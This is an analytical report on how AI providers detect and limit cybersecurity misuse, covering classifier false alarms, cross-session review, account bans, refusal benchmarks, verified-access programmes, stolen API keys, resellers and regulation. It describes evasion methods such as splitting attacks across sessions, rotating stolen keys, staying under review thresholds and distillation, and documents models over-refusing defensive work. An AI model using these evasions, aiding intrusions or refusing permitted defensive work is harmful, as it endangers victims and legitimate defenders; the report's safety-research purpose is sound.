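Most people who ask about security are not criminals, so even a good classifier's alarms are mostly false. In a hypothetical example, a provider handles one million security-related sessions, and one in 1,000 is malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 900 malicious sessions and 9,990 innocent ones.

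| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 900 |
| Innocent | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8%, are correct. If the provider banned everyone the classifier flagged, it would ban 11 innocent users for every malicious one.

Catching more attackers would barely change this. Even if a classifier found all 1,000 malicious sessions, only 9% of the sessions it flagged would be malicious. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of innocent sessions would instead raise that figure to 47%. Investigators have to find the real cases among the false alarms, so providers have a strong reason to reduce false alarms even if they care only about stopping attackers.

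At ten minutes per flag, people would need about 1,800 hours to review all 10,890. Suppose a second automated check keeps 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 95% of the false ones. That would leave 810 correct flags and about 500 false ones, which people could review in about 220 hours. About 62% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the system would miss 190 malicious sessions instead of 100.

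The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on similar examples may both mistake the same penetration test report for an account of a crime. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Providers don't publish the share of security sessions that are malicious, so outsiders can't work out the real proportion of false alarms. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of an earlier coding model, warned that automated systems could mistake legitimate security work for misuse and send it to an older model. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but that can still be a large portion of security professionals' work.

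### Reviewing whole sessions and accounts

Someone can split an attack into requests that each look innocent. For example, they might ask a model to tidy a list of servers in one session, match staff accounts to those servers in another, and translate a progress note for a manager in a third. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers users who combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow, so OpenAI assesses the risk of whole operations and campaigns.

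A reviewer can learn more by looking at the requests together, as a second calculation with invented numbers shows. One user in 1,000 is again malicious, and a malicious user is three times as likely as an innocent one to send each request.

| Requests considered together | Chance that the user is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 87% |

No sensible provider would block a request on a 0.3% suspicion. After eight such requests, the same weak evidence would justify an investigation.

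The calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats each request as independent. A penetration tester may make all eight requests in an ordinary week, so long-term review can separate an attacker from a system administrator much better than from a tester. To tell an attacker from a tester, a reviewer needs other evidence, such as a series of victims in unrelated countries or a plan to sell the data. GTG-2002's ransom notes would have shown that the user was an attacker, but by then the criminal already had the files.

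Anthropic weighted the training data for Fable 5.1's classifiers towards long-running agentic work because such work makes large-scale abuse possible. According to Guru and colleagues, the company is also developing signals for patterns that span many steps, such as an agent choosing its next target without asking anyone.

OpenAI also uses an account's history to change how Astra behaves. For accounts it considers higher risk, it can switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use security work, and its monitors take in more context. Astra may then refuse a request even if it would grant an identical one from a new user.

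Attack documentation makes this kind of review easier. When an agent reads a persistent campaign record at the start of a session, the targets, stolen credentials and earlier steps all enter one conversation, even if the operator spread the work over weeks. A classifier that reads the file has far more evidence than one that reads a single command. Operators could keep vaguer records, but these would be less useful to later sessions or to colleagues.

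A provider can review activity across sessions only if it can link them. OpenAI describes this limit for a different monitor, one that checks for misbehaviour by Astra itself and cannot link some requests because they carry no lasting identifier. Misuse checks face a similar problem with business customers, because one company's account may carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI lets these customers label each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole company.

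Reviewing activity over a longer period also reduces users' privacy. To find a pattern over several weeks, a provider has to keep conversations, or at least scores and summaries of them, and link them to a person. Penetration testers may have promised their clients not to share test results with anyone.

### Investigations and bans

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company reviews accounts that pass certain risk thresholds and may temporarily limit their access to its most capable cyber models while it investigates suspicious activity. Human reviewers examine some cases. OpenAI says its decision depends partly on how severe the activity is and whether it is repeated. The company can add monitoring, restrict what the account may do, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account.

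Investigators can use evidence that no classifier has, such as matches between an account's internet addresses and those of known groups, news of a breach, or a tip from outside. Anthropic compared internet addresses in the GTG-1002 case, and a tip led it to the radio propagandist in Bangui. In principle, an investigator could also ask the supposed client whether it had ordered a test, which is the only direct way to check permission.

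This takes time, and in the GTG-2002 and Mexican cases the attackers already had their victims' data when Anthropic banned the accounts.

Banning an account also does not take back what the model has already written. If the operator has kept an up-to-date campaign record that another model can read, they may lose little more than the time it takes to set up a replacement. Investigators can reduce the damage by warning the victims, who can then change the passwords listed in the record.

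OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where much work is dual-use. An account ban works the same way whether the user is a criminal requesting another summary or a security tester in the middle of a contract.

### How well the safeguards perform

Anthropic tested trained refusal with 122 requests to Claude Code. Half were malicious, such as requests for malware or secret monitoring software. The rest were sensitive but permitted, such as requests to scan networks or analyse penetration test output. Anthropic ran each request ten times without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

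| Model | Refused malicious requests | Helped with permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse about 59 of 610 malicious attempts and failed to help with about 10 of 610 permitted ones. The difference between refusal rates of 90.3% and 90.7% is only two or three attempts, which is too small to be meaningful.

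Opus 5 helped most often and refused least, which suggests a trade-off between the two goals. Anthropic found the same pattern in an earlier comparison, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious Claude Code requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. The trade-off is not fixed, however, since Mythos 5 matched Sonnet 5's refusals and was more helpful.

How often a model refuses, and how it ranks against other models, also depends on the task. In a separate test, models received 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, including surveillance and unauthorised data collection. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, the reverse of their order on Claude Code.

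In a harder test, OpenAI had other models write prompts designed to get past the refusals of its earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol refused less often here than it does in everyday use because the prompts targeted models of its generation. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to resist the attackers it trained against. Astra's 91.5% and Mythos 5.1's 90.3% come from different prompts, so comparing them does not show which model is safer.

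Results for complete systems are better. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of Anthropic's scale in a test of whether they flag harmful examples, so the test can no longer reveal their remaining weaknesses. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one way around Fable 5's safeguards in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only this technique, which Anthropic already knew about.

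Four outside companies looked for ways past the safeguards on OpenAI's Astra and found none that met the criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's automated search did find some that got the model to help with attack code, and the company then added protections. Anthropic considers it extremely difficult, but possible, to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards.

None of these tests gives a separate score for writing an intrusion report or summarising stolen data. The closest match is Anthropic's set of permitted requests, in which the model is expected to help analyse penetration test output. A model would lose no points on that set for writing up a criminal's results as readily as a tester's.

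Several of the tests concentrate on exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. OpenAI's outside testers measured how well a model could still write exploits after someone had got past its safeguards. Anthropic's draft scale for such bypasses has a similar emphasis, rating them by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find. A bypass that gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other criteria. One that only produced well-organised campaign notes would probably rate low, since people and older models can write those too.

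Anthropic argued in its September threat report that AI adds more risk by letting attackers work faster and on more targets at every stage of an intrusion than by writing exploits in bulk, which many commentators worry about. Record-keeping is part of the attackers' work. If Anthropic is right, its published tests of exploit writing miss much of the risk, and a test of long operations that included record-keeping would be more informative.

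Tests of influence operations have a similar gap. Anthropic asked its models to run multi-week campaigns to discourage voters or inflame social divisions, and the fully trained versions refused. Real operators often asked for less, such as when they had ChatGPT polish a work report on a campaign that people were already running. A model's refusal to run a campaign is weak evidence of how it would handle that request.

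Evidence from actual misuse is more encouraging but still limited. All the cyber operations in the September report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. But Fable was generally available for only the last few months of the period, and Anthropic can report only what it detected. Anthropic's safeguards also continue to change. On 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version, again with strong cybersecurity protections on the public model.

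Safeguards also block legitimate defensive work. Without verified access, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to show that a flaw is real. For vetted users it completed 92%, so the safeguards caused nearly all the failures. Astra completed 7.4% of red-teaming tasks, in which defenders imitate an attacker, without verified access. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but its safeguards still interrupt users more often than those of Opus 5.

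### Whether to block documentation requests

The cases give some reason to block requests for attack documentation. If GTG-1002's operators had kept their records by hand, they probably could not have attacked as many organisations at once.

But in that campaign Claude was also carrying out the attack. A classifier that recognised the operation should have stopped the break-in, and a separate rule about notes would have added little. Such a rule would matter most when a model only does the writing, as GPT-4.1 did in Mexico, but it would also be hardest to apply then, because the text contains much less evidence of a crime.

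Defenders also write these documents every day. A company that has just been broken into may need to find out within hours which accounts the intruder used and which files are gone. If a model refuses to summarise the logs because they describe an attack, staff have to do it by hand while the intruder may still have access.

In the invented example, a rule that blocked every flagged session would stop 900 malicious users and 9,990 innocent ones. If each user lost an hour, the rule would be worthwhile only if an attacker's lost hour prevented more than 11 times as much harm as an innocent user's lost hour caused. That is possible, since delaying one extortion attempt could save a hospital far more than a few hours of office work. It is less likely if the attacker writes the report without the model, as many of the attackers in these cases could have done.

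Anthropic's test for prohibited uses is whether a capability helps attackers much more than defenders. This is better than a rule about all reports. The table applies the test to documents from the earlier cases, but the judgements in it are not Anthropic's.

| Document | Use to a defender | Who gains more? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a server and its weaknesses | Deciding what to repair | Unclear |
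| List of which passwords open which systems | Deciding which passwords to change first | Unclear |
| Inventory of stolen files | Warning the people affected | Unclear |
| Estimate of how much a victim can pay | Advising the victim in a negotiation | Usually the attacker |
| Ransom note based on a victim's real accounts | Almost none | The attacker |
| List of private citizens for police "control" | None | The abuser |

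A provider could refuse the last two with little harm to legitimate users. A request to estimate what a victim can pay is a harder case, because insurers and negotiators make such estimates too. For the first three, the text alone will rarely be enough to decide whether to refuse.

A provider can help with those requests and still count them as evidence. One summary of a server should not get anyone banned, but three hundred, covering machines in several unrelated organisations, would be a good reason to look at the account. The provider could then read the summaries, which may name the victims and describe the next step. OpenAI was able to connect a refused request for a plan against Japan's incoming prime minister with a later status report because both came from the same account.

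When a person reviews such requests only after their number reaches a threshold, the attacker receives some useful documents before anyone intervenes. A low threshold would shorten that period but send more penetration testers' work to investigators. Providers have not published their thresholds, and they have a good reason to keep them secret, since an attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it.

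## Verified access, stolen accounts and models outside a provider's control

The text of a request rarely shows whether the user has permission, so providers have started to check the user as well. Under verified or trusted access, security professionals who prove their identity and occupation get help that the provider refuses to others. These checks give only partial evidence of permission, because a passport and a professional certificate don't show that the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test.

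### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, announced three levels of verified access in place of one.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
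| Specialized Access | Tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists the entry requirements. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs a credential that outsiders can check, such as an industry accreditation. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services, and supply a client reference, a contract or a redacted test report. The other three requirements matter because models write test reports so well that a report alone would be weak evidence. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

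In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. This confirmation is the programme's closest equivalent to evidence of permission, but it is a promise about future work, and Anthropic does not say that it checks individual approvals.

Extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent remain banned in every tier. Verification therefore helps most with ambiguous documents, such as a summary of a server's weaknesses, and should not lead a model to write a ransom note. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. People review some of the conversations that Anthropic's automated checks flag.

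Work for clients needs separate approval from Anthropic. Under the main arrangement, the security firm's staff must review the finished report, and the client never sees the model's raw output. The staff can therefore catch the model's errors before the client reads the report, though GTG-1002's operators also reviewed Claude's findings and took only minutes to do it.

### OpenAI's two tiers

In April 2026, OpenAI planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In August, OpenAI split access into Daybreak Blue, for general defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for advanced testing and research.

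Blue made little difference to how often GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most sensitive requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the model completed 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as developing exploit chains, with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

By late November, OpenAI was accepting applications for Red only from organisations, although a few individuals had access as exceptions. People with only Blue approval get the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and reduced refusals only on some older models. An individual with Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, can use that company's strongest model with adjusted safeguards.

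OpenAI monitors approved users and requires them to attest that their work is lawful and authorised. Since September, individuals have needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the login is theirs. Users may test systems they don't own with explicit permission, but they may not resell access or build it into a product for customers.

### Who is left out

Invented numbers can illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of a verified-access programme. Suppose 10,000 people want advanced security help, of whom 100 are criminals and the rest are professionals. The programme approves 80% of the professionals and 2% of the criminals.

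| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7,920 | 1,980 |
| Criminals | 2 | 98 |
| Criminals' share of the group | 0.03% | 4.7% |

The provider can now help the approved group with little risk, although the two criminals in it get much better help than before. But 1,980 professionals are left in a group where the share of criminals is almost five times that of the original 10,000, so the provider has more reason to refuse them even if their requests are the same as before.

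Independent testers, new firms and anyone who works without an employer's backing are most likely to be in that position. Neither company lets individuals apply for its red-team tier, and Anthropic does not offer its programme on the free plan.

The wait for approval also excludes people. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, and says Red Team decisions are currently taking longer. A company that discovers a break-in on Saturday morning needs a list of its compromised accounts the same day, so it has to apply before a break-in happens.

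Complaints about blocked defensive work began before the tiers. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described asking Claude Code to help explain a malicious program that searched for login tokens. Claude Code refused and pointed the author to the verification programme. The newsletter reconstructed the request from memory, so outsiders can't examine the exact text the classifier assessed. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

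Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised a different criticism, arguing that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. These companies have a commercial interest in the decisions. Anthropic sells a security product, Claude Security, that runs on Claude Mythos 5.2, and competitors need Anthropic's approval to build on the same model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

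### One model under two names

Providers use verified access to decide who gets looser safeguards. They can also withhold their strongest model from general release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the number of initial partners at roughly 50, while Axios had reported about 40. The partners used the model to search their own software and found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations.

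That month Anthropic also announced Fable, which offers the same underlying model to the public with stronger safeguards. The product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos as available to vetted organisations, but the verification programme's more detailed rules include it in Defense Access, which individuals can apply for. In about six months, access to Mythos widened from some 50 partners to anyone who passes an identity check and describes suitable work.

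Because Fable and Mythos share one model, anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards may reach abilities meant for Mythos users. In the summer of 2026, the US government imposed export controls after someone found a way around the safeguards, and both became unavailable for a time. Poireault reported their return on 1 July.

OpenAI has mixed the two approaches. It released GPT-6 Astra broadly but withheld its advanced cyber abilities, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes. It also trains separate cyber models for approved organisations.

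Restricting access to a model helps only for a limited time. On one of Anthropic's tests of simulated attacks, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users, scored 61.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. By then, only those safeguards kept the public from using the ability that Anthropic had restricted.

Those safeguards are becoming less intrusive. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and Anthropic considers its protection equally strong, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Protection could be equally strong if most of the requests that are no longer blocked were harmless. The drop alone isn't evidence of that, because a filter that let more attackers through would also block fewer requests.

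The strongest cyber model may not be the best choice for writing reports. When OpenAI tested how well its models find flaws and write them up, the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

### Attackers who look like paying customers

Programs usually access a model with an API key, a long password that the provider also uses to identify whom to bill. Anyone who steals the key can use the model through the owner's account. All the stolen keys described in Anthropic's September report came from customers' systems, and none of the attackers broke into Anthropic.

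GTG-50029, the activist who attacked European political organisations, used only stolen keys for a month and switched between them so that the attacks mixed with the owners' normal traffic. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. GTG-50020's system automatically switched to a victim's keys once it had them.

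A stolen API key can be resold, and an attacker who uses one charges the usage to the owner and benefits from the owner's reputation. That reputation weakens the account reviews that should catch a long campaign. The provider sees an established software company with years of ordinary use, and the attacker's requests may be a small part of its traffic. If the attacker rotates ten keys, the evidence is spread over ten customers. If the provider bans the account, the victim loses access too.

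The campaign records may still reveal the attacker. If an agent reads the same list of targets under several customers' keys, a provider could link those keys by comparing the text. Anthropic does not say whether it found GTG-50029 this way.

Verified accounts especially attract thieves because they have looser safeguards. Anthropic says groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

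This is why Defense Access, the verification programme, requires its members to give a second proof of identity at login and to use a new API key at least every seven days. Under that rule, the key that the ShinyHunters affiliate used for three weeks would have expired within a week. From 15 December 2026, members may no longer use long-lived keys. These rules protect only accounts in the programme, however, and an attacker can steal an ordinary customer's key instead.

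### Unauthorised resellers

Some people buy access from resellers that Anthropic has not approved. These resellers open accounts in bulk with false identities, stolen cards or stolen keys, and pass their customers' requests through those accounts. The buyers include people in countries Anthropic does not serve, such as China and Russia. Anthropic sees the reseller's accounts but not the person behind each request.

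The largest examples in the September report concern AI companies rather than hackers. The companies wanted training data, but the examples show how such networks spread their traffic across accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese lab Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were divided evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, a rate that is much easier to notice.

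A reseller can also deceive its customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold discounted "Claude" access but secretly sent customers' requests to another model. Its software also stole the customers' real Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers. If a criminal had bought this service thinking it was Claude, Anthropic would not have seen their requests.

Resellers of model access often save the conversations that pass through them, and some sell the transcripts. An intruder who keeps a campaign record through a reseller therefore exposes the victim's passwords and files to strangers, and that data may end up in another company's training set.

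Anthropic looks for groups of related accounts and tries to identify the organisation behind them, since banning accounts one at a time achieves little. Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts soon after Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic can also require suspected resellers to verify their identity, and bans those who fail.

### Models that run on the attacker's own computer

The developer of an open-weight model has no account to ban and no conversations to read. An attacker who runs the model privately can also undo much of its training to refuse harmful requests.

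Good evidence on how capable these models are in attacks is harder to find than evidence on the leading commercial models. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, August 2026) reported growing concern among researchers about cheaper models. Only some cheap models are open-weight, so this only partly supports the concern about open-weight models.

The September report also describes an indirect risk from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic found in its own research that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous abilities, including in hacking, even if the copied answers contain little on the subject. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have all released open-weight models. Anthropic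 competes with these labs. It published no scores for the distilled models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Safeguards on the original model can still hinder copying. Another Chinese lab, Zhipu, tried to copy Fable's hacking ability but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker.

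Open-weight models are good enough for attack documentation, since they now outperform GPT-4.1, which wrote the reports in the Mexican case. Running a large one takes expensive hardware, and renting that hardware leaves records with the hosting company, but a smaller model on a good desktop computer would be enough for much of this work.

A provider's refusal policy can deny attackers its best agent, but they can still use private models to write their notes. Refusing too much may also push legitimate testers towards those models, where nobody watches for misuse.

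### Measures that work whichever model wrote the notes

AI companies can combine what each has seen of an operation. In one fraud case from the September report, Anthropic passed its findings to other AI labs whose models had done some of the work. Guru and colleagues describe how it also shares indicators and attack methods with governments and other companies. Sharing can help later victims but rarely helps the first, since some of the September break-ins took only two or three hours.

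Victims need specific warnings. GTG-50029 had tampered with one organisation's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. An organisation told only about the break-in might have restored those backups. A provider that has read the attacker's records may be able to tell the victim which accounts and machines are listed in them. Anthropic says it contacted victims in the ShinyHunters cases.

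Ordinary security measures provide most of the protection against these attacks. Anthropic found that the September attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen credentials, unpatched devices and exposed services. Basic precautions contained the intruder at the Monterrey water utility, and requiring a second proof of identity at login would have stopped many of the FortiGate break-ins. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quotes experts who think established controls can largely manage the threat.

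A stolen access token, like those the ShinyHunters affiliates copied, can bypass a login code sent to a phone because it works after the owner has already logged in. Tokens that expire quickly limit the damage. Anthropic also advises customers to guard AI keys as carefully as any other credential for their live systems, and to buy access only through authorised sellers.

Patching depends on someone finding the flaw and the owner installing the fix. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source software. The US government has a coordination programme called Gold Eagle. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said its promises were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Finding 10,000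 flaws makes that decision more important, because few organisations can fix everything at once.

### What the law requires of providers

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses such a risk. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The duties also apply to open-weight models, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't monitor private use or withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

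A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, including cyber offence, which covers models that make attacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging. An agent that runs a large campaign and keeps its records would fall under this risk, but a single request to tidy up an intruder's notes probably would not. Neither the Act nor the code requires a provider to refuse such a request.

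American proposals also focus on the developer. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, found that none of the ten bills protects researchers who use AI in good faith. A Michigan bill would have large developers plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Read broadly, "assisted" could include writing a report. The bill does not specify which documents to refuse, but a company unsure how broadly the word applies has a reason to block more security work.
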